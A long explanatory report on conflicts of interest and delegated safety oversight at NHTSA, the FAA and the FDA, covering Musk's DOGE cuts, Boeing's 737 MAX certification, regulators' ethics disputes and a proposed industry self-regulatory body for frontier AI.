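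The first reports of the cuts gave different numbers because only some included buyouts. NHTSA said it had laid off 4% of its staff, according to Laing (2025), in *U.S. auto safety agency that’s probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*. It had 805 employees in the 2024 fiscal year, so 4% is about 32 people. The Washington Post counted 70 to 80 departures, about 10%, including people who had accepted buyouts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency that regulates Elon Musk's*.

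The cuts hit automation specialists harder than most, removing three people from a team of about seven working on the safety of automated vehicles. The Financial Times found that many of the roughly 30 people dismissed came from the automation office, according to an excerpt in The Jackpot's *Musk’s Doge fired self-drive car safety experts at agency that regulates Tesla*. One of the dismissed engineers told the Post that very few people in the federal government had been able to understand the safety case for Tesla's vehicles, and that such expertise was now "almost nonexistent".

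NHTSA described the reductions as modest. It said it had "retained positions critical to the mission of saving lives" and was still considerably larger than four years earlier. It was indeed larger at the time, having grown from about 600 people to about 800 under President Biden. But the agency did not explain in its statement why half of a seven-person team was less than critical, and it is hard to see how an agency preparing for robotaxis could spare them.

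The automation team's members were most likely cut because they were easy to dismiss. NHTSA had created the team recently, and several members were still on probation. DOGE was removing probationary staff across the government, including about 400 at the Federal Aviation Administration. None of these reports shows that Musk picked out the team himself.

It isn't clear that the cuts helped Tesla. An unnamed Tesla manager told the Financial Times that firing the automation staff was "sheer madness" and that the company should lobby for a larger NHTSA, according to Carscoops' *Musk’s DOGE Purges NHTSA Experts On Self-Driving Risks, Guess Who Benefits?*. The manager thought Tesla needed national rules for automated vehicles before it could expand its robotaxis. Tesla also planned a "cybercab" without pedals or a steering wheel, which needed an exemption from NHTSA's standards, according to ZME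 Science's *Musk's DOGE fires federal office that regulates Tesla's self-driving cars* (2025). A weaker agency might be more lenient with Tesla's existing cars but take longer to approve its new ones.

Musk was a special government employee, so section 208, the criminal law on financial conflicts, applied to him and treated Tesla's financial interests as his own. The conflict did not depend on whether Tesla gained. A decision only that agencies should dismiss probationary staff was probably too general to count as a "particular matter" under the law. A decision to shrink an office that oversaw a few developers of automated vehicles would have been much more likely to count as one. Two House members, Gerald Connolly and Emily Randall, wrote to the Transportation Department's top ethics official in April 2025 to ask about his involvement.

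Trump and Musk had promised that Musk would stay out of decisions that conflicted with his businesses. Musk later denied there was a problem and said all of the team's actions were public, so people would point out any conflict they saw. But the public could not see who chose the NHTSA employees to dismiss, or why.

Recusal is also badly suited to a job like Musk's. Cummings could avoid Tesla and still work on other carmakers, but Musk could not help decide how many automation engineers NHTSA needed without affecting Tesla, because the same engineers oversaw Tesla and its competitors. The White House could have prevented this conflict by excluding NHTSA and the other agencies that regulate his companies from his remit.

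NHTSA was therefore stricter about an adviser's opinions than the White House was about a chief executive's financial interests, although US law treats financial conflicts as more serious. One reason may be that Cummings had superiors at the agency who could order her to step aside, while Musk's position depended on the president.

### Whether Tesla's investigations suffered

NHTSA's investigations of Tesla continued. In early 2025 Sean Duffy, the new transportation secretary, said he would let the inquiry into Full Self-Driving proceed, according to Reuters. That inquiry covered 2.4 million cars and had begun after four crashes, one fatal. Shepardson reported that Steve Bradbury, the nominee for deputy secretary, promised senators a fair and objective approach to Tesla. In April NHTSA had eight active investigations of Tesla.

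An open investigation can still go slowly or end in a weak remedy if too few people understand the evidence. When Condon asked NHTSA whether the cuts would affect its Tesla cases, the agency replied only that it would enforce the law on all manufacturers.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees NHTSA, told a 2026 hearing that the agency had opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024, according to Transportation Today's *Congress members warn ‘gutting’ NHTSA puts Americans at risk*. This is the best available figure, but it covers the whole industry, not Tesla specifically. She blamed the lack of resources, which is plausible, though a new administration might also have chosen to open fewer cases. There is good evidence that the cuts made NHTSA less able to investigate Tesla, but so far none that anyone dropped or softened a particular case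 for Musk's benefit.

### Staffing and skills in 2026

Cantwell also said that NHTSA had lost a quarter of its employees and that its automation office had at one point been down to four people. The second claim fits the Post's report that a team of about seven lost three people.

The first figure is harder to confirm because it is far larger than the losses reported in February 2025 and she gave no headcount. The table shows what it would mean.

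| Point in time | NHTSA staff |
| --- | --- |
| Start of the Biden administration | about 600 |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 675 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 805 |
| After the departures reported in February 2025 | about 730 |
| If the agency lost a quarter of its 2024 staff | about 600 |

The last two figures are estimates based on the 805 employees of 2024. If Cantwell is right, about 125 more people left after February 2025, which returned NHTSA to its size at the start of 2021. Its claim to be considerably larger than four years earlier would then no longer be true, while the number of automated cars on the road has grown.

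Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the same hearing that companies were asking the public to trust them, and that capable officials needed to question their evidence. He was astounded that the country's automated driving office "could fit in the McDonald's".

The agency's problems with expertise began before the cuts. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined whether the Transportation Department had the skills to oversee automated cars, trains and planes. The people GAO interviewed said the work required expertise in regulation, engineering, data analysis and cybersecurity. GAO's *Automated Technologies* (2020) reported that the department had surveyed its staff in 2016 and 2020 and found gaps in some of these skills, including regulatory expertise. But the department had not checked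 its staff's skills in data analysis or cybersecurity, so it couldn't know how serious any gaps there were.

GAO made four recommendations:

- Identify all the department's cybersecurity jobs and include those that matter for automation in its workforce plans.
- Assess skill gaps in the main jobs that oversee automated technologies.
- Measure regularly whether efforts to close the gaps are working, and provide training.
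- Find out which recruiting methods, such as special pay, actually attract the right people.

The department accepted the third recommendation in part and the other three fully. All four were still open in 2026. In January the department told GAO that it had not yet assessed the skill gaps and would do so once it had a dedicated workforce planner, but it gave no date for hiring one. In June GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) named workforce gaps as one of three areas needing the department's prompt attention.

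Ann Carlson, who was leaving as NHTSA's acting head, told the Associated Press in January 2024 that the agency had the people and know-how to regulate high-tech vehicles. The recall of 2 million Teslas a month earlier gave her some grounds for saying so. But the department still hadn't done the assessment that could have confirmed her claim, and the cuts came a year later.

NHTSA has also been slow to make rules. By July 2026 the agency had finished one rule on automated vehicles, was working on ten more and planned to withdraw another, according to the Congressional Research Service. It began work in 2020 on one of the unfinished rules, a framework for judging whether automated driving systems are safe, and was still analysing public comments six years later. Competing priorities and complex rules can cause such delays, as can staff shortages. But without a standard test, the agency depends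 even more on specialists who can judge each company's evidence.

### An administrator from Apple

Jonathan Morrison, a lawyer, has run NHTSA since September 2025. He previously worked for California's new car dealers' association, served as NHTSA's chief counsel from 2017 to 2021 and then joined Apple. The Senate confirmed him on 18 September in a vote on several nominees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Auto Safety Chief Nominee Confirmed by US Lawmakers* (2025). He took over the Tesla investigations and became the agency's first Senate-confirmed head since 2022.

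His move from Apple provoked no campaign like the one against Cummings, but it raises some of the same questions. The usual rules on shares and former employers could bar him from matters involving Apple but not Tesla.

A bias objection to Morrison would be that he is too sympathetic to technology companies, the opposite of the objection to Cummings. The law firm Foley & Lardner took his background as a sign that the administration wanted to help companies develop advanced vehicle technology. But a guess about his outlook based on his career is weaker evidence of bias than a public statement about a particular product. His four years as the agency's chief counsel should help him use its legal powers, though he will still need engineers to tell him whether a company's safety case is sound.

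## The FAA: relying on the manufacturer's own engineers

Unlike NHTSA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each design before it enters service, and checking every part of a modern airliner would take far more engineers than the agency employs. The FAA therefore relies on delegation, letting a manufacturer's own employees carry out checks on the agency's behalf.

### How delegation works

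At Boeing, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The FAA authorises a unit inside the company to act for it, and approves a manual that sets out what the unit may do.
2. Boeing picks experienced employees as unit members and continues to pay them. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member.
3. For each new aircraft, Boeing writes certification plans, which explain how it will show that each system meets the FAA's rules. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to leave to the unit.
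4. Boeing's engineers carry out the analyses and tests. A unit member reads the results and, if satisfied, signs a finding that the design meets the rule. The finding counts as if an FAA engineer had made it.
5. The FAA checks a sample of the unit's work and issues the final design approval itself.

When investigators examined the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 42 staff. If each of the 42 had spent 1,600 hours a year only supervising, each unit member would have received about 45 hours of attention, little more than a working week. The actual time was shorter because the FAA staff also had their own certification work.

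Unit members are not federal employees, so section 208, the criminal law on financial conflicts of interest, does not apply to them. If it did, it would bar them from nearly everything they do for the FAA, because their employer gains whenever they approve a design.

### The case for delegation

The people who design a new aircraft usually know the most about it. A Boeing engineer who has spent ten years on flight controls will know which tests are hard to pass and where earlier models had trouble. An FAA engineer who covers several projects may never learn any one system that well.

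Delegation is also faster and cheaper. Manufacturers can get routine findings signed without waiting for a government engineer, and the FAA's own specialists are free to work on unfamiliar designs. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He had an interest in defending the system, but the FAA would have found it very hard to recruit even half that many people.

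Supporters can also point to the safety record. US airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, while manufacturers' employees did most of the certification work. This shows that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but it is weak evidence that delegation itself is safe, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed.

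### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of a much older aircraft. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

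Originally, MCAS acted only in steep, high-speed turns and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It also activated only if readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the force on the aircraft agreed. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the force reading. MCAS could now be set off by a single faulty angle sensor, and could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it.

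This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit early in the project. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of them, or about 91%, and the unit eventually approved the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

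Boeing had presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system, and it didn't send the FAA any certification documents explaining the 2016 change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements told the inspector general that they had not known. The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

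Delegation was therefore only part of the problem. One FAA office had the crucial fact and failed to pass it to another, which could have happened even if the agency's own engineers had kept all 87 plans. But an engineer who had to sign the safety assessment would have had a strong reason to ask what the software did. An international team of regulators that reviewed the certification in 2019 thought FAA specialists would probably have asked for a closer look if they had known the details.

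Boeing also misled the agency through people outside the unit, which better rules for unit members would not have prevented. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

### Pressure on unit members

The House transportation committee investigated the aircraft for eighteen months and published its final report in September 2020. It obtained an internal survey from 2016 in which 39% of the unit members who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how many approved something they thought unsafe. But checks are unlikely to be reliable when more than a quarter of the people doing them are afraid to report pressure.

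Boeing had strong commercial reasons to play down MCAS. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed that training.

Some of the committee's evidence suggests a subtler problem than intimidation, which is that unit members did not always tell the FAA what they knew. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would bring more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system. A unit member agreed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Unit members knew about the test, but the committee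 found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

Even without threats, these employees may have come to share Boeing's view of what counted as a problem, because they worked beside its designers every day.

The inspector general's 2021 review likewise found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make its members independent enough, and that the FAA had not yet focused its oversight on the riskiest work. Engineers in the FAA's Boeing office were also struggling to balance supervision with their own certification work.

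### The 2020 reform act

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA must approve new unit members individually, and assign FAA advisers whom they can consult.
- A company supervisor who harasses or interferes with a unit member can face a civil penalty.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including changes to systems that can act without the pilot's input.
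- The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how people will behave.

The last two would have mattered most for MCAS, because they would have required Boeing to report the 2016 change and the FAA to examine the four-second assumption. The first two address pressure. The four do little about unit members who sincerely agree with the designers, though these members can now ask an FAA adviser for a second opinion.

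The act also called for an expert panel to examine safety culture and delegation at Boeing and other large manufacturers. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, after interviewing more than 250 people. It found a "disconnect" on safety between senior managers and other employees. Boeing had changed the unit's reporting lines, which made interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough.

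That finding shows how hard it is to protect an inspector who works for the company she inspects. A penalty can deter an obvious threat, but it is difficult to show that an inspector got a slightly smaller raise because she reported something unwelcome. The FAA could reduce the danger by requiring someone outside the production business to set unit members' pay, although Boeing would still pay them.

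### How much authority Boeing has regained

Besides approving designs, the FAA must certify that each new aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's unit used to issue many of these certificates. The FAA took the task back for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, because of manufacturing problems.

In 2025 the agency began to reverse this. It renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years from June. From 29 September it let the company issue certificates for some 737 MAXs and 787s, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch the production line more closely.

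The agency had a reasonable argument. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. The FAA itself had been issuing the certificates for new MAXs for more than four years by then, and its officials had not caught the fault when they signed off on the plane at the end of production. An inspector on the factory floor while the bolts were off would have had a better chance. But trading certificate work for factory inspections is worthwhile only if the FAA has enough inspectors to send.

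The FAA has also had trouble staffing its airline inspections. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told a House subcommittee in March that a third of the inspector posts in the FAA office overseeing United Airlines were vacant. The agency sometimes used video for inspections that would usually need to be done in person. Those inspectors check an airline's maintenance, not Boeing's designs, but the vacancies show how sampling weakens when nobody is available to do it. In June GAO told the Transportation Department that the FAA still needed more complete information about gaps in its most important skills.

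### The FAA's own specialists

The FAA also employs a small group of chief scientific and technical advisers, who are senior specialists in subjects such as flight controls, software, human factors and, more recently, AI. They advise the engineers who handle individual aircraft. They work across many projects and can compare one company's methods with another's. Because the FAA pays them, a manufacturer can't affect their raises.

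They are too few to replace 1,500 unit members, and they only advise. On the 737 MAX, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart and threw out debris. Boeing argued that the change was impractical, and FAA managers sided with Boeing over their own experts' objections. The managers may have had defensible reasons, but the case shows that hiring independent experts does not guarantee that anyone will follow their advice. An agency could make that advice harder to ignore by requiring managers to explain in writing why they disagreed.

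These specialists will matter more as manufacturers add machine learning to aircraft. To certify flight software, engineers usually write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test that code. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so no line of code corresponds to "recognise a runway in rain". Engineers have to check other things, such as whether the training images covered enough kinds of weather and how the system behaves in conditions that weren't in its training data.

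In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, whose behaviour is fixed before they go into service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in use. Learned systems are easier to certify because the system that flies is the one engineers tested. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses, gain experience and work with industry groups on technical standards. The roadmap also advises against describing AI as though it were a person, partly because that makes it unclear who is responsible for what the system does.

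The roadmap is a sensible plan but not a certification standard. Until there is a standard, the FAA will have to judge such systems largely case by case, and a manufacturer may know far more than the agency about its own training data. The FAA was at the same kind of disadvantage with MCAS, which was much simpler software.

### The SpaceX engineers

In early 2025 the FAA brought in several engineers from SpaceX, a company it regulates. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January, killing 67 people, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Elon Musk's team for help with the ageing air traffic control system. The engineers arrived as advisers in February, with ethics waivers allowing them to work on matters that could affect SpaceX.

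SpaceX needs the FAA's permission to launch rockets. In September 2024, the agency had proposed fining it $633,009 for alleged licence violations, and Musk had threatened to sue. SpaceX also owns the satellite internet service Starlink, which the FAA was testing at one site in New Jersey and two in Alaska. Critics feared that the engineers would steer contracts to Starlink, or that FAA staff would hesitate to be strict with a company whose employees advised their boss.

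The administration's supporters replied that air traffic control urgently needed good engineers, and that the FAA had struggled for years to modernise it. One of the engineers, Ted Malaska, wrote on X that he was working "without biases for the safety of people that fly". SpaceX said it did not intend to take over an existing contract, and described Starlink as a possible partial fix. Before the engineers arrived, the FAA had already begun considering satellite links for remote sites in Alaska, where weather data often failed to get through.

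The FAA needed the help, and the engineers plausibly wanted to give it. But they had a conflict of interest, because they still worked for SpaceX and the law treated its financial interests as theirs. The arrangement's main weakness was that it was too broad. The FAA could have kept most of the benefit of their expertise by having them diagnose faults in its network while excluding them from launch licences and from any choice between Starlink and its competitors.

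No public evidence shows that the engineers made the FAA more lenient toward SpaceX's rockets. After a Starship broke up in March 2025 and scattered debris near Florida and the Bahamas, the agency required an investigation, as it had after an earlier failure. But its decisions in SpaceX's favour became easier to suspect. In May the FAA approved 25 Starship launches a year from Texas, up from 5. It had been studying the change since before the engineers came, but anyone who distrusted the waivers had little reason to assume the approval was impartial.

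### Bryan Bedford's airline shares

Bryan Bedford ran Republic Airways, a regional airline, for more than twenty years before the Senate confirmed him as FAA administrator on 9 July 2025. He owned a multimillion-dollar stake in Republic and promised in his ethics agreement to sell it within 90 days, by about 7 October.

In December Senator Maria Cantwell, whose committee oversees the FAA and NHTSA, accused him of missing the deadline. She wrote that he appeared to have kept the shares in violation of his agreement, and demanded an explanation. By then Republic had merged with Mesa, another regional airline, and its shares were publicly traded, so a delay could have changed how much he received for them.

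Bedford's defenders could point out that shares in a private airline are hard to sell, especially during a merger. The merger closed on 25 November, seven weeks after his deadline, and gave the shares a public price for the first time. Selling earlier might have meant accepting a poor offer from a buyer who knew he had to sell. Section 208 also applied to him throughout, so he was supposed to stay out of matters that affected Republic's finances whether or not he had sold.

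That explains why selling would have been difficult, but Bedford knew about the merger when he made the promise, because the airlines had announced it in April. If 90 days was unrealistic, he could have asked before the Senate vote for more time. Recusal is also a poor substitute for a sale when the official leads the FAA, because many of the agency's decisions about pilots, airports and airline safety affect Republic along with its competitors.

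Critics also objected to Bedford's opinions, a concern that a prompt sale would not have resolved. Most new US airline pilots need 1,500 hours of flying experience. In 2022 Republic asked the FAA to let graduates of its own training programme qualify with 750 hours, and the agency refused. At his confirmation hearing, Bedford declined to promise that he would keep the rule unchanged. Families of people who died in a 2009 crash had campaigned for the rule and saw his answer as a warning. Others thought he was right that flying hours are a crude measure of skill.

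This is a bias objection, and not a strong one by the standards courts apply to rulemaking. Bedford had a view about a general policy, based on long experience, and had not said that evidence couldn't change his mind. But he held that view while running an airline that would have saved money under a looser rule, and keeping the shares past his deadline made it harder for him to argue that his view came only from experience.

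### Would AI developers be allowed to check themselves?

In 2026 the administration and several AI companies considered a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces standards for its own industry. This would give the AI industry more control than Boeing has. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

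The government initially planned to take part. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

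In September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports and decide which outside auditors were qualified, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had not said how it would enforce the rules.

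On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page accord. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, examined its wording in the Council on Foreign Relations article *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt controls and audits, which commits them to nothing anyone could verify. They use "will" only in promising to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

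A week later, the Council on Foreign Relations published *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. In it, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, predicted that Jay Clayton, the head of the administration's new AI task force, would give the six companies an "implicit green light" to form a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows the model well because he used to chair the SEC, which oversees FINRA. The government had not announced any decision to allow such an organisation.

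The plan differs from delegation at Boeing in several ways that matter.

| Question | Boeing and the FAA | The AI body as planned in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the standards? | The government | The body the companies set up |
| Who approves the people who check? | The FAA | The body, by certifying auditors |
| Who can take the power back? | The FAA | No government agency |
| What protects checkers from pressure? | Civil penalties for interference | Nothing announced |

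The AI body could avoid one weakness of Boeing's unit by using outside auditors, because a developer could not cut an outside auditor's raise for an unwelcome finding. But a developer that chose and paid its own auditor could hire a more agreeable one next time. The body could prevent this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

It would also need a rule about changes made after testing. Suppose Halden, the imaginary AI developer from earlier, passes its safety tests with a model that can only answer questions. A month later, it lets the same model run programs on customers' computers without supervision. This resembles what Boeing did when it expanded MCAS. The original test results would be little help in judging the new risk, so Halden should have to report the change and test the model again before releasing the new version to customers.

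The FAA's most important safeguard is probably its power to take back the work it delegates. It used that power against Boeing in 2019, and the company waited six years to regain part of that work. An AI body with no regulator behind it would lack this safeguard. A government agency would need both legal authority over the developers and staff who could do the tests themselves. The US AI institute has some of the staff but not the authority. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, some people working on the plan doubt that the institute has the resources either. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide the testing.

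The same article lists possible leaders and scientific advisers, some of whom had not yet been approached. The list includes Paul Christiano, who advises the US AI institute and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. If he took the post and kept his other two roles, he could help set a standard for OpenAI while also advising the government on how to test it and overseeing its foundation. A private body would not have to follow federal ethics rules, so it would need its own conflict-of-interest rules.

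Nguyen thinks self-regulation can work, but he doesn't think anybody will trust six companies to define safety and judge themselves. He notes that FINRA has thousands of members and an independent board with directors who represent the public. He would open the AI body to hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups, which could appeal to a government overseer if the body rejected their advice. That would improve the body's legitimacy, but an overseer who could only listen would have much less influence than the FAA has over Boeing.

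Others want stronger public control. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation and concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The 737 MAX case supports that view and suggests it may not go far enough, because delegation failed there even under a public regulator's supervision.

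Another concern is that the largest developers could write standards that only they can afford to meet, which would hurt smaller companies and those that release their models for anyone to download. The administration seems to share some of this concern. In October it described the companies' request for a broad exemption from antitrust law as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies wanted the exemption to slow development together, which goes well beyond agreeing on tests. But competitors who set common standards may also need some assurance that regulators won't treat their meetings as collusion.

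*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents. The deadline falls in February 2027, around the time the companies hope to have their own body running. As of early December, the companies had not announced that body's launch, and the government had not said what powers, if any, it would keep over it.

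## The FDA: outside advisers, disclosed ties and waivers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employs its own scientists to review new medicines and high-risk devices, so it doesn't rely on manufacturers' engineers the way the FAA does. For difficult decisions, it also asks panels of outside experts, mostly doctors and professors, to question the company and vote in public. Drug and device companies pay many of these experts to run trials or give advice. Because the FDA records the votes and discloses some of the ties, researchers have been able to test whether the money affects how the experts vote.

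### How an advisory committee works

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, each covering a field such as cancer drugs. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), standing members serve for up to four years, generally as special government employees. The FDA adds temporary members when a meeting needs specific expertise. The two committees that review opioids, for example, each have 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers. Each committee may also have a non-voting industry representative, who is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules.

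If the meeting is about a particular drug, the company presents its data and then FDA reviewers present their own analysis, according to BioPharma Dive. Members question both sides and vote on questions the FDA has written, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

Before the meeting, the FDA screens the members:

1. Agency staff choose the topic and decide what expertise the meeting needs.
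2. Each member fills in a confidential form listing investments, jobs, consulting work, grants and other relationships linked to the topic. The form also asks about the finances of spouses and dependent children.
3. Ethics staff look for financial conflicts and for appearances of partiality, which the FDA calls "appearance issues".
4. If they find either, the FDA recuses the member or decides that it needs the member's expertise. It then grants a waiver for a financial conflict or an authorisation for an appearance issue.
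5. At least 15 days before the meeting, the FDA publishes any financial waiver, with the type and size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it. It doesn't publish authorisations, because it believes federal ethics rules generally forbid that.

Suppose Halden, the imaginary AI developer, applies to sell a chatbot that treats depression, and three advisers have views or ties that might matter.

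| Adviser | What the FDA can do | What the public learns from the FDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns $20,000 of Halden's listed shares | Recuse her or grant a waiver | The waiver and the reasons for it |
| Is active in a patient group that Halden funds | Recuse him or authorise him to take part | Nothing about an authorisation |
| Has written that chatbot therapy is dangerous | Usually nothing | Nothing |

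The FDA can remove a member whose demonstrated bias prevents objective advice, but the third adviser would probably have to say much more than that to be removed.

### How often the FDA grants waivers

GAO counted recusals and waivers on the FDA's drug committees from June 2018 to September 2024. Its opioid figures continue to May 2025.

| Committees | Invitations to members | Recusals | Financial waivers |
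| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opioids | 496 | 15 | 1 |
| Cancer drugs | 673 | 57 | 24 |
| Other drug committees | 1,893 | 66 | 27 |

Recusals amounted to about 4.5% of all these invitations, and waivers to about 1.7%. Both were more common for cancer drugs, perhaps because companies run so many cancer trials that it is hard to find a specialist who hasn't worked on one.

The only opioid-committee waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competitors of the company under review. The FDA judged that it needed the member's expertise and that the holding, less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate, was too small to affect the advice. The public could read that reasoning before the meeting and disagree with it, but could not do so with the redacted SEC waiver described earlier.

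Congress passed a law in 2007 that capped waivers and lowered the cap each year, then removed the cap in 2012. Even so, no more than about 4% of meeting participants received waivers in any year from 2015 to 2024.

One weakness of the screening is that the FDA relies on what members report. Agency officials told GAO that they don't check other sources because they consider them unreliable or not directly relevant. In February 2024 an FDA panel reviewed TriClip, a heart device made by Abbott. Fortune (2024) reported that the FDA hadn't disclosed Abbott's payments to panel members, although they were listed in Open Payments, a public federal database. The database listed payments to 10 of the 14 voting members, totaling about $650,000 over seven years, some of it for research.

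The database didn't link any of the payments directly to TriClip, and nothing suggests that the panel members broke a rule. Payments that ended years ago may not count as a financial conflict. But comparing each member's form with a free government database would take the FDA very little time, and it would catch both accidental and deliberate omissions.

The second weakness is that outsiders can't see how the FDA decides what counts as a conflict. In 2019 the agency withdrew its published ten-step procedure to update it. Congress had required new guidance in 2012, but the FDA hadn't issued any by March 2026. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the guidance and publish its current method in the meantime. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, agreed.

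### Patient representatives

The FDA pays less attention to the ties of members who represent patients and consumers. These members rarely take company money themselves, but many help run advocacy groups that do.

*Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in a group that received money from drug companies that year. At about 11% of meetings, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. These figures are probably underestimates, because the study counted a group as having no drug-company donors if it didn't publish a list of its donors.

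The form members fill in is part of the problem. It covers such relationships in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention advocacy groups, so even a conscientious patient representative could easily leave it blank.

### How far the FDA follows the vote

Committee votes are only advice, but the FDA's decisions usually match them. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes on drugs between 2010 and 2021 with the agency's eventual decisions and found that they matched 88% of the time.

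The FDA followed the committee's vote more often when it was favourable. It approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that received a favourable vote (97%). It eventually approved 20 of the 60 that received an unfavourable vote, typically about two years later, when the company may have had better evidence. The FDA rarely asked the committee to review any such evidence.

Agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees doesn't prove that the committees influenced the agency. They may persuade the FDA, or they may reach the conclusion its staff had already reached from the same data. The FDA also chooses the committees' members and writes the questions they answer.

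The agency can also avoid an awkward vote by not holding a meeting. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. The FDA had reason to be wary by then. Earlier that year, it had damaged its reputation by approving the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it.

### The committee for digital health

The FDA set up a Digital Health Advisory Committee in 2023 to advise on technologies such as AI. The committee first met in November 2024, to discuss medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had by then authorised nearly 1,000 devices that used AI, none of which used generative AI.

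Most of those devices do one narrow task, such as marking a possible tumour on a scan, and a reviewer can compare the marks with diagnoses doctors later confirmed. A generative model may answer the same question differently each time, and nobody can list every question a patient might ask it. It may also run on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can change.

FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) records the committee's advice on testing devices before sale, managing their risks and monitoring them in use. Members wanted companies to define exactly what a device is for, measure how often it produces fabricated information, and keep checking it in hospitals, where its performance may vary between sites.

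A year later, the committee discussed generative AI for mental health, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). One of the FDA's hypothetical examples was a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression. Members thought such products could help people who can't find a therapist, but worried that a chatbot might miss signs that a patient was suicidal. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting was not about the general chatbots that many people already use for support. Much of the risk may come from those chatbots, which the FDA generally doesn't review.

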